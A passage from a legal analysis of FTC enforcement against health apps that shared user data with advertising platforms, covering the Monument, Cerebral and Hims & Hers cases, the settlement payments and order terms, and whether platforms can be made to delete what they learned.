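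Enforcement is less certain. Ferguson, who joined the 2024 dissent, now chairs the FTC, and all its remaining commissioners are Republican appointees. They could leave the broad definitions in place without using them. In *Ring the Alarm*, Tatum (2026) welcomes the new definitions but criticizes the FTC's inconsistent enforcement of the Rule.

### Sharing without consent as an unfair practice

Unfairness charges can cover more apps than the Rule does, because the FTC can bring them whether or not a company keeps personal health records or is subject to HIPAA. The FTC made the same two kinds of unfairness charge as in the BetterHelp case, over poor safeguards and over sharing data without consent.

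Some of the evidence that GoodRx had poor safeguards came from the company itself. Until February 2020, marketing staff needed no formal review to create events that revealed users' drugs. GoodRx's own audit that April found it had lacked formal policies on sharing data.

It is harder to show that sharing was unfair when the company had made no promises. The FTC would have to establish three things:

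- **Substantial injury.** The FTC relies on the same likely harms as in the BetterHelp case, such as stigma. It doesn't have to find a person who has already been harmed, because a practice can be unfair if injury is likely. But a court might want evidence that advertising platforms' systems cause such harm.
- **No reasonable way to avoid it.** In the case against Monument, the FTC argued that the company's promises made users unlikely to search a dense privacy policy for contradictions. It could not use that argument against a company that had promised nothing. It could say instead that users can't see trackers, which would be persuasive unless the company had clearly disclosed them.
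- **No greater benefit.** The FTC says little about this. A company could argue that well-targeted advertisements bring people into treatment. The likely reply is that it can advertise without telling Facebook which drug each person takes.

The FTC sets a demanding standard for consent. Monument's settlement, reprinted with the complaint in Clym's *The FTC Has Taken Action Against An Alcohol Addiction Treatment Service*, requires the company to explain, separately from its privacy policy, what it will share, why and with whom. Under that standard, a user doesn't consent by accepting general terms or closing a banner.

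Congress has not passed a general law requiring this kind of consent for health data, so companies have some grounds to object that the FTC is creating one through settlements. However, Congress deliberately wrote a broad ban on unfair practices, and the FTC must still prove injury in each case.

### Monument and the law on addiction treatment

Monument offers support groups, therapy and prescriptions to people who want to drink less. The complaint against it is dated April 11, 2024, though some reposts give 2026. During sign-up, the company told people that anything they entered was "100% confidential, secure, and HIPAA compliant". The Markup's *FTC Cracks Down on Telehealth Addiction Service Monument for Sharing Health Data* (2024) also quotes this claim.

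According to the complaint, Monument sent Meta events with names such as "Paid: Weekly Therapy" and "Paid: Med Management". It attached IP addresses, email addresses, first names and Facebook cookies, so Meta could match the events to accounts. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Pinterest, Reddit and five other companies also received events, most of which showed only that someone had signed up or paid. Because Monument treated only alcohol problems, even a "Sign Up" event revealed that the person was seeking help with alcohol.

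Monument estimated that it had disclosed the health information of up to 84,468 users. It could only give an upper limit because it hadn't kept track of what it sent. From 2020 to 2022, it recorded about 65,000 new community memberships and about 15,000 people using its doctors and therapists, so the limit seems to include nearly everyone who had signed up.

In June 2020, Meta told Monument to stop naming therapy and treatment plans in the events it sent. Monument changed two of the names to "Paid – A" and "Paid – B". In January 2022, a Monument engineer explained to Meta that A meant therapy every two weeks and B meant weekly therapy, much as a BetterHelp analyst had explained "AddToWishlist". The same month, an engineer warned that Monument was sending health information to Meta and suggested that it stop sending hashed email addresses. Monument kept sending data until at least December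 2022, when it removed its trackers after reading HHS's new guidance.

The complaint has five counts. Two allege unfairness, two allege false claims under Section 5, and one alleges a deceptive privacy claim under the Opioid Addiction Recovery Fraud Prevention Act. Congress passed the act in 2018, and despite its name, it covers treatment for any substance use disorder, including alcohol addiction. It bans the same unfair and deceptive practices as Section 5 but allows penalties for a first violation. Those penalties required proof of the defendant's knowledge, which the warnings from Meta and the engineer would have helped the government establish.

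The act would not help in a case against an app that treats only depression or anxiety. A company that also treats addiction can face penalties under the act, at least for how it handles those patients' data. Cerebral faced this risk because it treated thousands of people for opioid and alcohol addiction in 2021 and 2022.

### What Cerebral sent to other companies

Cerebral sold subscriptions for online therapy and psychiatric medication. The FTC's *The United States' Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties* (2024) covers trackers, mailed postcards, careless handling of medical records and obstacles to canceling. It has six counts:

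| Count | Charge | Law |
|---|---|---|
| I | False claims about privacy | Section 5, deception |
| II | False claims about data security | Section 5, deception |
| III | Poor safeguards, and using or sharing health information without consent | Section 5, unfairness |
| IV | False claim that users could "cancel anytime" | Section 5, deception |
| V | Unfair or deceptive privacy and security practices in addiction treatment | Opioid Addiction Recovery Fraud Prevention Act |
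| VI | Unclear terms, no informed consent and no simple way to cancel | ROSCA |

The FTC alleges that Cerebral's trackers sent data to 20 or more companies, including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. The complaint mentions medical and prescription histories in addition to the kinds of data Cerebral listed in its breach notice, such as answers to the mental health assessment. Cerebral itself reported the figure of nearly 3.2 million people to HHS, which makes it firmer than the FTC's "millions" in the GoodRx case, although it includes everyone who may have been affected.

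Cerebral used the data to advertise to existing users and to find people like them. It built lookalike audiences from users' email addresses and records of what people did on its site. The FTC alleges that it also targeted people based on signs of interest in a particular mental health condition or antidepressant.

Cerebral's privacy policy contradicted itself. In December 2020 the company expanded it to 15 pages and disclosed, five pages in, that it used Facebook's pixel and that Facebook could use the data for advertising. In the same policy, Cerebral assured users that it would not use protected health information for marketing without their consent.

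The FTC also sued Kyle Robertson, Cerebral's chief executive until May 2022. It alleges that he helped plan where to place the pixel in July 2019 and that some of the advertising accounts were in his name. He had approved company policies that required patients' authorization before Cerebral used their information for marketing. His approval is strong evidence against him because it suggests he knew Cerebral needed patients' permission.

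Robertson did not join Cerebral's settlement. The government filed an amended complaint on May 31, 2024, according to JD Supra. The new complaint added another former Cerebral executive and the telehealth companies Zealthy, Gronk and Bruno Health as defendants, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Sues Telehealth Providers and Executives for Unfair and Deceptive Conduct*.

### The postcards and other security failures

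On July 25, 2022, Cerebral mailed about 6,100 patients a postcard, without an envelope, inviting them to take part in a research study. Each card showed the patient's name and address, along with wording that indicated a diagnosis, treatment and a connection with Cerebral.

Cerebral's postcards affected far fewer people than its data sharing with advertising platforms did, but the harm is easier to understand. People who knew the patient, such as roommates, relatives or neighbors, could read the card, whereas an advertising platform's computers normally match a record to an account without anyone reading it. Patients could not have prevented the mailing, and Cerebral could have recruited for its study with a sealed letter. The postcards therefore fit the test for unfairness better than most of the tracking does.

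The FTC describes several other exposures:

| When | What happened | How many |
|---|---|---|
| May to December 2021 | Former staff and contractors opened records using logins that Cerebral had not canceled | 266 patient files |
| June to August 2021 | Unauthorized people opened a shared folder of medical files, and someone downloaded sensitive information from it | 880 patients |
| Found in January 2022 | Former staff or contractors viewed medication records | 19 patients |
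| September 2022 | Patients who logged in at nearly the same time saw each other's records | Not stated |

Cerebral discovered the problem with former workers' logins in October 2021 but took ten more weeks to fix it. In January 2022 it found that more than a quarter of the active accounts for its medical records system belonged to people who had left, one of whom had used the system 197 days after leaving. Cerebral apparently learned of the login flaw only when a patient reported that a stranger had seen his records, found his phone number there and called him.

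The postcards and the login flaw came after Robertson had left, so he can't be the only cause of the company's failures. The FTC also points to the company's spending. In April 2022 Robertson approved $211 million for the department that ran marketing and advertising, and $5.1 million for security and IT. The ratio alone proves little, because advertising is often expensive for a young company, but it is more damaging alongside the warnings he received. In November 2021, for example, the head of security advised against working with a company whose website left confidential information open to the public, but Robertson accepted the risk.

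### Subscriptions as a privacy issue

Cerebral charged users every month until they canceled. ROSCA, passed in 2010, allows this kind of online subscription only if the seller clearly discloses all material terms before taking billing information, obtains informed consent before charging, and provides a simple way to stop the charges.

Cerebral advertised "Cancel anytime", but for most of the period from October 2019 to May 2022, users had to email a request. Staff then questioned them and tried to persuade them to stay, and from October 2020 the company sent them a questionnaire. For about two weeks in April 2020, users could cancel by clicking a button. Cancellations rose, and Cerebral removed the button on Robertson's orders. Users with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder complained that the process demanded exactly what they found difficult, and one called it "predatory".

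The FTC says Cerebral charged people more than 56,000 times after they had asked to cancel and completed the questionnaire. It says the company collected over $8 million after such requests, much of which it never refunded. These losses are much easier to measure than the harm from a tracker. According to the FTC, the settlement's refunds were for people affected by Cerebral's cancellation practices.

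The FTC also used ROSCA to challenge the data sharing itself. It argued that the way Cerebral handled health information was a material term of the subscription, which the company should have disclosed clearly before asking for a credit card. Under this theory, an app that charges automatically could face penalties for hiding its data sharing, even if it doesn't treat addiction, keep personal health records or promise confidentiality.

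The theory is plausible for therapy, because many people choose online care for its privacy. But a company could argue that Congress meant only terms such as the price, the renewal date and how to cancel. Cerebral settled without contesting the point in court. The theory also depends on a recurring charge, so it would not apply to a free app that earns money from advertising.

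## The contested case against Hims and Hers

Hims & Hers is fighting the subscription theory that Cerebral did not contest. The FTC, Utah and Los Angeles County (acting for California) sued the San Francisco telehealth company in federal court on July 29, 2026. In October the company asked the judge to dismiss the suit. Every other company in the FTC's series of health advertising cases settled, so this case may produce the first court ruling on several of the agency's arguments.

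Hims began in 2017 with treatments for men, and now also sells prescriptions for anxiety, depression and weight loss. It has about 2.6 million subscribers, according to Claims Journal's *Hims Seeks Dismissal of FTC Suit Over User Data, Subscriptions* (2026). The FTC says new customers answer 5 to 15 questions about the treatment they want, create an account, and then answer 25 to 50 questions about their medical history. They then see a likely treatment and its price, enter their credit card details and submit the form to a medical provider.

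The first public version of the complaint had most of the evidence about data sharing blacked out. In *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan had to infer that the hidden passages described uploads of customer lists. A less redacted version, filed on August 18, confirmed this and included the figures.

### What the figures count

The FTC alleges that Hims sent health information to Meta by two routes:

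| Route | What Meta received | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Customer lists that Hims uploaded | Email addresses, grouped by the treatment people had sought | About 14 million addresses between September 2020 and June 2023 |
| Meta's pixel and Conversions API | Events containing email and IP addresses and a code for the treatment | About 8 million events |

Hims uploaded the 14 million addresses to create custom audiences, and Meta matched about 10 million of them, or 71%, to its users. Between March 2020 and September 2023, Hims also uploaded addresses to create 90 lookalike audiences.

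None of these figures is a number of people. Each of the 8 million events is either a "Complete Registration", for creating an account to seek a treatment, or a "Purchase", for submitting the medical form. If every customer did both exactly once, the 8 million events would represent 4 million people.

The same address can also appear on several lists. Hims allegedly gave Snap a list, dated June 2022, of everyone who had ever sought a prescription for premature ejaculation, and another that October that also covered nonprescription products. Judging by the lists' names, the second should have included nearly everyone on the first. If Hims updated its Meta lists in the same way, the 14 million addresses include many repeats.

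The two totals also cannot be added together, because that could count the same people twice. Hims allegedly compiled the lists from people who had registered or submitted a form, and those same actions triggered the events. The FTC says only that "millions" of people were affected, and does not say how many of them had sought mental health treatment.

### Audience names and code words

An email address from Hims reveals less than one from BetterHelp, because its owner may only have wanted help with hair loss. The FTC therefore relies on the labels that Hims attached to its lists and events. Hims called one audience "All Time Hims ED Purchasers", so Meta could learn that everyone on the source list had tried to buy treatment for erectile dysfunction.

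Other labels used code words. These examples concern mental health:

| Label | Where it appeared | What it allegedly meant |
|---|---|---|
| "Hers Apollo Signups" | Audience on Meta | Women's brand, account created for mental health |
| "Hers – Complete Registration – MH – 30d" | Audience on Meta | The same, apparently within the past 30 days |
| "M-R" | "Purchase" event sent to Meta | Mental health product |
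| "All_Time_Hers_Psych_Signups" | List uploaded to Snap | Everyone who had created an account for psychiatric treatment |

The FTC argues that the code word "Apollo" did not hide anything. Its better reason is that Hims had told Meta what the codes meant. Meta's marketing staff wrote "Apollo (MH)", "Zeus (ED)" and "Atlas (PEJ)" in internal messages, referring to mental health, erectile dysfunction and premature ejaculation respectively. The FTC also argues that the codes were easy to work out because Hims treated only a handful of conditions. That is true of an abbreviation like "MH", but nobody could tell from the word "Apollo" alone which condition it meant.

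BetterHelp and Monument also allegedly explained their disguised labels to Meta. The evidence against Hims goes further because it comes partly from Meta's own messages and shows that the explanation reached the people handling the advertising. The FTC also alleges that Meta used the health information in its advertising services, but does not quote the emails that it says prove this.

Hims might have used the code words because it knew it should not share the information, but they might equally have been ordinary project names. The FTC doesn't need to establish which, because a company can deceive customers without intending to.

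The FTC alleges that Hims sent data to Snap as well as Meta, and the five lists it names for Snap contained over 1 million addresses in total. Hims also placed pixels from 13 other companies on its site, including Google, TikTok and Reddit. The FTC alleges that "many" of these pixels sent similar events, but gives no numbers.

### When a "purchase" was not a purchase

The FTC is careful to describe the data as showing the treatments that "Hims said" people were seeking, because of the other half of its case, which concerns billing. It alleges that Hims advertised free consultations, but that in most states a provider could prescribe a drug without further contact with the customer. Hims then allegedly charged the customer immediately and started a subscription.

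One customer who completed a mental health assessment said they were open to medication but wanted more information. According to the customer's complaint, Hims automatically prescribed the antidepressant Lexapro and charged $147. In 2023, the company's chief executive reviewed data suggesting that up to 10% of cancellations by mental health patients came on the day they enrolled. He wrote that this was "wild" and meant the patients did not want what they had received.

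The "Purchase" event fired when a customer submitted the form. If the FTC is right about the billing, Hims told Meta that people had bought psychiatric treatment when some of them thought they were asking a doctor a question. Such a record is sensitive even if the customer didn't mean to buy treatment, and that customer would have had no reason to expect it to exist.

### Whether a privacy policy can correct an advertisement

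Hims made its privacy claims mostly in marketing. Until at least late August 2023, it said on its homepage that sensitive information was "only accessed by the medical providers managing your care". It promised a "100% online, private, and secure process" in online advertisements, and called the service "totally private" or used similar words in television, radio and podcast advertisements. Influencers called the service "discreet" in posts Hims had approved. The FTC alleges that Hims shared health information with advertising platforms until at least May 2024.

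Hims's main defense is that it disclosed the sharing. In a brief filed on October 22, its lawyers argued that its privacy policy "clearly discloses the existence of the third-party advertising" at issue, so no reasonable customer could have been misled. They also argued that the words "private" and "discreet" described how people got care online, according to The Dispute Index's *Hims defends its privacy disclosures against FTC health-data allegations* (2026).

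Hims was more candid in its policy than BetterHelp was. In the May 2023 version, which Zweifel-Keegan quotes, Hims said it might give advertising partners identifying information to show a customer personalized advertisements or to reach other people with similar interests, which fairly describes custom and lookalike audiences. It said this might include sensitive information "such as health data or information about your sex life".

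Even so, the defense has several weaknesses, one of which is timing. The list uploads to Meta ran from March 2020 to September 2023, so the May 2023 version could cover at most the last five months. Earlier versions may have contained the same language, but The Dispute Index notes that the passage quoted in the brief does not establish which version applied when.

The policy also made an exception for "Protected Health Information", a HIPAA term. A customer who thought of Hims as her doctor would reasonably assume that the exception covered her answers to 50 medical questions. Whether it did depends on who collected the answers and how they billed. If HIPAA did protect the answers, the policy did not say that Hims could share them with advertisers, so the defense works only for information outside HIPAA. The policy's one example was also milder than the alleged conduct. In the example, a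 person reads a web page about balding or erectile dysfunction and later sees advertisements. Hims allegedly put a customer's name on a list after she submitted a medical form.

The homepage is the biggest problem for Hims. For about three months in 2023, the company stated there that only visitors' medical providers saw their sensitive information, but disclosed in its privacy policy that advertisers might receive it. A company can more easily use fine print to clarify a vague claim than to reverse a clear one. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against a company that mailed people small checks and disclosed in fine print that cashing one would sign them up for paid internet service. The court held that a mailing can mislead through its overall impression even if it contains truthful disclosures.

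Hims has a better argument about "discreet". To someone buying treatment for erectile dysfunction, the word could easily mean a plain package and no waiting room. The strength of its argument about "private" is somewhere in between. The FTC maintains that a company is liable if any reasonable reading of its statement is false. But the judge could find that Hims promised nothing about advertising data by using these words alone, and still let the FTC's claim about the homepage go ahead.

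A privacy policy may satisfy a privacy statute even if it doesn't correct a misleading advertisement. Venable's *FTC and States Take Action Against Hims & Hers* (2026) notes that California and Utah sued Hims under their consumer protection laws, although both states have general privacy laws with rules for sensitive data. Zweifel-Keegan suspects that California avoided its privacy law because Hims had made the disclosures it requires.

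This argument matters more than it would have in the earlier cases. The FTC charged GoodRx, BetterHelp, Premom, Monument and Cerebral with unfairness as well as deception, so it had a claim that did not depend on what users understood. Both of its Section 5 privacy counts against Hims allege deception, one over false claims and the other over failure to disclose the sharing adequately. If the judge decides that the policy told customers enough, the FTC has no unfairness count to rely on.

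### Whether data sharing is a term of the subscription

The FTC argues that ROSCA required Hims to disclose the "material terms of the transaction" before taking billing information, and that these terms included its sharing of health information and the dates of the first charge and of refills.

The FTC had already made this claim against Cerebral in 2024, although the law firm Alston & Bird's *FTC and States Sue Hims & Hers over Subscription Billing* (2026) describes the Hims & Hers case as the first time the agency has done so.

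Data sharing may well be material to someone seeking psychiatric medication, but it is harder to establish that it is a "term of the transaction." Alston & Bird observes that the FTC used to limit the phrase to terms concerning the payment itself, and warns that under the broader reading, the country where a product was made could also be a material term.

A court could avoid that result by distinguishing what customers receive from what they give up. The country of origin is a fact about the product, whereas permission to use a customer's health information is something she gives the company, much like money. Hims's defense gives this reading some support, since a company that relies on its privacy policy as permission to share data treats the policy as part of its bargain with customers.

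The theory would protect users less than it seems to, however, because Hims asks for a credit card at the end of its form. By then, Nora would have answered dozens of questions, and Meta could already have received the event reporting her new account. A clear notice beside the credit card box would satisfy ROSCA but come too late to stop that disclosure. The theory would not protect people who created an account but never paid, because ROSCA regulates charges.

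Hims's more basic objection to the ROSCA claims is that customers sign a one-year contract, pay for it monthly, and must actively renew it after that, Claims Journal reports. If that takes the subscriptions outside ROSCA, the data-sharing theory fails along with the billing claims. But the FTC reproduced a Hers checkout screen for anxiety and depression treatment where the company described its product as an "automatically-renewing subscription" costing $147 every 90 days "until you cancel". Hims will have to explain how that fits with a contract that ends after a year.

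### Five more states and the ruling to come

On November 10, 19 days after Hims asked for dismissal, the FTC filed an amended complaint with five more states. The number of counts rose from nine to 16, according to Rijo (2026), in *Hims & Hers faces seven states*:

| Plaintiff | Counts | Law |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | I to III | Section 5: two counts over privacy, one over the intake form |
| FTC and every state except Utah | IV to VI | ROSCA |
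| California | VII and VIII | False Advertising Law; Unfair Competition Law |
| Utah | IX | Consumer Sales Practices Act |
| Arizona | X | Consumer Fraud Act |
| Florida | XI and XII | Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| Nebraska | XIII | Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act |
| Ohio | XIV and XV | Consumer Sales Practices Act; rule on the word "free" |
| Wisconsin | XVI | Deceptive Trade Practices Act |

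The states make some claims that the FTC did not. Florida's second count alleges that sharing health data was an unfair practice, and California alleges that it invaded customers' privacy under the state constitution. Either claim could survive even if a court ruled that Hims's policy defeated the deception charges, although the policy would also help Hims argue that customers had agreed to the sharing.

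Hims told the court that the FTC "cannot manufacture deception by ignoring what H&H told consumers". Judge Vince Chhabria scheduled a hearing on its motion for January 7, 2027. An amended complaint normally replaces the original, so Hims may have to file a new motion, which could delay the hearing. The court had not ruled on any of the claims when Rijo wrote in November, and the FTC lists the case as pending.

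At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. A ruling for the FTC would therefore not establish that Hims did what the agency alleges. The result may also be mixed, as it was in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026), where another judge of the same court granted part of Uber's request to dismiss the FTC's case over Uber's subscriptions and denied the rest.

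Hims may have another defense to the privacy claims. To sue in federal court for an injunction, the FTC needs reason to believe that a company "is violating or about to violate" the law, and the sharing the FTC describes runs only to May 2024, more than two years before the suit. The FTC anticipates this argument by saying that Hims changed its practices, if at all, only after learning of the investigation. That is a reasonable ground for concern about future violations, but it is weaker than the evidence on billing, which the FTC says still misleads customers.

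### Fewer privacy cases since 2025

The suit is unusual for the current FTC. Between February 2023 and April 2024, the agency brought five cases against health companies over data sharing. By Zweifel-Keegan's count, it announced only one new privacy case under Section 5 in the 18 months between its change of leadership in January 2025 and its suit against Hims. That was a settlement in March 2026 with the owner of the dating app OkCupid, which had allegedly given an unrelated company access to users' personal information despite its privacy promises.

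The two remaining commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, had promised this change. Both said they would focus more on violations of specific statutes, such as those on children's privacy and credit reporting, than on the FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive practices. In the same period, the agency settled cases against Disney under the children's privacy law and Amazon under the credit reporting law.

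Three of the FTC's five commissioner seats were vacant when it sued Hims, and the Supreme Court had recently confirmed that the president can dismiss commissioners at will. The vacancies explain less than the change of priorities does, because two commissioners are enough to bring a case. They approved both the original and amended suits 2 to 0.

The case against Hims fits these priorities better than it first appears, because half of the FTC's own counts rest on a specific statute, ROSCA, and the privacy counts, like the case against OkCupid, concern broken promises. Neither case suggests that the agency would now pursue an app that made users no promises and then shared the information they disclosed.

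The case is also weak evidence of a renewed interest in health privacy. The FTC sent Hims a formal demand for information in October 2023, under the previous leadership, as part of an investigation into its subscriptions. Ferguson and Meador could have dropped the privacy claims that came out of that investigation, but they chose to file them and then bring in more states. That shows they were willing to finish a strong case that included billing complaints, but not that they would start a new one over data sharing alone.

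## Fines, refunds and orders, and whether they change conduct

If the FTC proves only its Section 5 privacy charges against Hims & Hers, the judge can order the company to stop sharing health information, but can't order penalties or refunds. Any money would have to come from the subscription claims under ROSCA or from the states' claims. The six companies that settled earlier paid from nothing to $7.8 million, partly because of these limits on the FTC's powers.

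### Where the money comes from

Section 5 does not list the practices it forbids, so a company may not know in advance that the FTC will object to a particular one. Congress mostly reserved civil penalties for companies that had clearer warning. The FTC can seek these penalties from a company that knowingly breaks a specific rule, such as the Health Breach Notification Rule, or that violates an existing order against it. Violating ROSCA or the Opioid Addiction Recovery Fraud Prevention Act also counts as breaking an FTC rule.

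Refunds used to be easier for the FTC to get. For decades it sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows injunctions, and judges also made defendants return money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorize such payments. According to *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (Freeman and Bowling, 2026), the agency then signaled that it would rely more on other remedies, such as making companies delete algorithms.

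The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19 of the FTC Act. If a company broke an FTC rule or the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, the agency can sue in court directly. If the company violated only Section 5, the agency must first win an administrative case, then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. BetterHelp faced only Section 5 charges, so a contested case could have taken years, but the company agreed to pay $7.8 million. The FTC called this its first action to return money to people whose health data a company had compromised.

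The FTC announced its settlement with Flo three months before the *AMG* ruling, so the ruling does not explain why Flo paid nothing. Flo also faced charges only under Section 5. The National Law Review's *FTC Settles with Fertility Tracking App For Alleged Deceptive Data Sharing Practices* notes that Flo would still have costs from complying with the settlement.

The maximum civil penalty in 2023 was $50,120 per violation, so GoodRx's $1.5 million penalty equals the maximum for about 30 violations. The FTC alleged breaches involving more than 500 people. A court might have counted the violations differently, but the settlement was probably far below the legal maximum.

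Other penalties reflected what the companies could afford. Premom's penalty was $100,000 for that reason, according to the Justice Department's *Mobile Health Application Developer Ordered to Modify Business Practices*. The law firm Choate's *Fertility App Premom Faces FTC and State AG Adtech Enforcement* puts Premom's total cost at $950,000, including claims by Connecticut, Oregon, the District of Columbia and users.

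Monument paid none of its $2.5 million civil penalty. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) suspended the whole amount based on the company's sworn financial statements. Monument must pay in full if it misstated its finances, but sharing health data again would not make the suspended penalty due. The government would have to seek a new penalty for that.

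The six settlements nominally total about $27 million, of which the companies had to pay about $16.5 million. Only BetterHelp's $7.8 million was meant to compensate people whose data a company had shared. The government keeps the penalties, and Cerebral's refunds are for people it kept charging after they asked to cancel.

### What the orders require

| Term | Flo | GoodRx | BetterHelp | Premom | Monument | Cerebral |
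|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None | $1.5 million penalty | $7.8 million for refunds | $100,000 penalty | $2.5 million penalty, all suspended | Nearly $5.1 million for refunds; $10 million penalty, $8 million suspended |
| Advertising ban | None | Disclosing health information | Disclosing treatment information, or any personal information to target the same person | Disclosing health information | Disclosing health information | Using or disclosing personal information, with limited exceptions |
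| Consent for other disclosures | Health information | Health information | Any personal information | Health information | Health information | Any personal information |
| Data that recipients must be asked to delete | Health information | All data on users from July 2017 to April 2020 | All data shared without consent | Some data, at four companies | All data Monument shared without consent | None announced |
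| Limits on keeping data | None announced | Published schedule | Published schedule | Published schedule | Published schedule | Schedule, plus deletion of most data not used for care, payment or operations |
| Notice to users | Affected users | Email; 180 days on sites and apps | Email | Email; six months on sites and app | Email to users not already notified | On website |
| Outside assessment | An independent review | Every two years for 20 years | Every two years for 20 years | Every two years for 20 years | Every two years for 20 years | Every two years for 20 years |
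| Duration | Normally 20 years | Ban is permanent | 20 years | Ban is permanent | Ban is permanent | Ban is permanent |

The consent duty applies to disclosures that the advertising ban does not prohibit. Monument and GoodRx must both tell users what they will share, why and with whom. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) also requires GoodRx to say how each recipient may use the information. BetterHelp can list types of recipient, such as "advertising partners", if it links to a page that names the recipients.

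The bans have exceptions. GoodRx may still send a platform data to measure how well its advertisements work, though it would normally need the user's consent. Premom has the same exception, but the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2023) adds that the company doing the measuring can't use the data for anything else. That condition would rule out a platform whose standard terms let it use the data it receives to improve its own products.

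The five later orders also don't require consent for sharing data with contractors that handle it only on the company's instructions. A company under one of these orders can therefore hire an analytics firm without asking each user, as long as the contract stops the firm from using the data for its own purposes.

The orders against GoodRx, BetterHelp, Premom and Monument let each company set its own deadlines for deleting data. The companies must publish a deadline and a business reason for every type of data, and they can't keep anything indefinitely, but a company could still set a long deadline and hold a user's answers for years. Cerebral's order goes further. According to the FTC, Cerebral must delete most data it does not use for treatment, payment or health care operations unless the user agrees to let it keep the data.

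Some of the most useful duties concern records. BetterHelp must write down who decided to collect or share each type of information and why, and must test every pixel and SDK it uses to disclose data. If it again left such decisions to an untrained employee, the records should include that person's name. Every six months, GoodRx must save images of the screens where users enter information. These would preserve the kind of evidence the FTC needed in the BetterHelp case, where the company kept rewording the promise beside its medication question.

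### How Cerebral's advertising ban differs from BetterHelp's

Before 2023, the FTC let companies keep sharing health data for advertising if they explained it clearly and users agreed. Flo's order works this way. GoodRx was the first company to accept an outright ban on this sharing, according to The Markup's *The FTC Is Taking on Telehealth's Data Sharing Problem, Starting with GoodRx* (2023).

BetterHelp's ban stops it from disclosing treatment information to other companies for any advertising, and from disclosing other personal information to target ads at the person it describes. The ban on disclosure for targeted advertising applies even if users consent, as the law firm WSGR's *FTC Announces Settlement with BetterHelp for Disclosing Consumers' Health Information* (2023) notes. BetterHelp's ban covers only disclosure to others, while Cerebral's also covers the company's own use of the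 data, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Joint Stipulation for Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2024).

On a plain reading, the two bans would treat Nora's data as follows:

| What the company wants to do | BetterHelp | Cerebral |
|---|---|---|
| Upload her email address after she signs up, so Facebook can show her advertisements | No | No |
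| Build a lookalike audience from people who signed up | No | No |
| Build one from visitors who never signed up or answered a question | Yes, with their consent | No |
| Use her answers about depression to choose a promotion on its own website | Yes | No |
| Measure advertising with visitor data that reveals nothing about health | Yes, with consent | Yes, normally with consent |

Cerebral's version of the ban suits a company that can advertise to users without a platform's help, for example through its own app. An LLM companion could do this by recommending a product during a conversation, and BetterHelp's ban would not prevent it because the companion would not be disclosing anything to anyone.

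### What $7.8 million meant to BetterHelp and its users

People who signed up for BetterHelp and paid between August 2017 and December 2020 were eligible for refunds. If the more than 917,000 people who became paying users in the United States from 2018 to 2020 split the money equally, each would get at most $8.50, about the price of one day of therapy at BetterHelp's lowest rate of $60 a week.

The size of each refund depends on how many people file claims. According to Freeman and Bowling, 103,152 claimants shared $15.3 million in the FTC's case against Avast, a security software company accused of selling browsing data. The average payment was as high as $148 only because most of the people affected presumably did not file.

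A refund could reveal that someone had sought therapy. The FTC therefore had BetterHelp give its customer list to an independent administrator, who can't pass customers' identities to the agency. BetterHelp pays for the administrator separately, so the cost doesn't reduce the refunds.

The payment was also small compared with BetterHelp's sales. If those 917,000 users each paid for only four weeks at the lowest price, they paid about $220 million, and $7.8 million is 3.5% of that. Discounts would raise that share, but users who stayed longer than four weeks would lower it, probably by more.

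BetterHelp could replace the money quickly through Facebook advertising alone. By 2021, the new paying users that this advertising brought in each quarter would have paid between $7.2 million and $14.4 million for their first four weeks. BetterHelp would have to pay therapists out of that revenue, so its profit would be smaller.

The revenue added by data sharing is a better measure of deterrence than total sales, because BetterHelp would have sold a lot of therapy without sharing anyone's data. The FTC says that using email addresses and information about past therapy to find similar people helped bring in "millions of dollars in revenue". That figure is too vague to show whether BetterHelp repaid much of what it gained or only a fraction.

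### Whether platforms must give up what they learned

Most of the orders require the app's operator to write to each company that received its data, enclose the FTC's complaint, and demand written confirmation that the recipient has deleted the data. The orders do not require recipients such as Facebook, Google and Snap to comply, because a settlement binds only the company that signs it and those three signed none of these. GoodRx, BetterHelp, Premom and Monument can resume permitted dealings with a recipient once they confirm that it received the request, even if it never confirms deletion.

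The Premom order required less. The company had to tell every recipient about the FTC's allegations, but had to request deletion from only four. It had to ask the Chinese analytics companies Jiguang and Umeng to delete everything they received in a set period, and Google and AppsFlyer to delete only health information.

The FTC would normally have to charge a platform and prove that the platform itself broke the law before forcing it to delete data. Platforms can defend themselves by pointing to their terms, which prohibit apps from sending health information. That defense is weaker where an app's staff allegedly told Facebook what the app's disguised labels meant, as at BetterHelp and Monument, but the FTC did not charge Facebook in either case.

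Users have sued Meta themselves. In 2025 a jury found it liable over data from Flo, and MediaPost reports that in February 2024 a judge refused to dismiss a suit by Cerebral users.

Even a cooperative platform can't easily remove the effect of a person's data on its advertising models. Suppose Facebook trains a model to predict who will sign up for therapy. Each event used in training slightly adjusts the numbers the model uses to make predictions. Facebook can later delete Nora's event and remove her from every custom audience, but the adjustments from her event remain. The only sure way to remove them is to retrain the model without her data or stop using the model.

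The FTC has required companies to delete models that they held themselves. Avast, for example, had to delete users' browsing data and any models, algorithms or software it had developed with that data. Premom's order defines "Affected Work Product" as models built with users' information, but its section on deletion does not include them. Premom also could not have deleted a model that belonged to Google.

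Models trained on an app's old data are probably a smaller privacy problem than the old user profiles a platform keeps. One app's events are a tiny part of what a large platform trains on, and their influence should fade as the platform retrains on newer data. But a stored record linking Nora's account to a therapy service could affect which advertisements she sees for as long as the platform keeps it.

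### Evidence that companies comply

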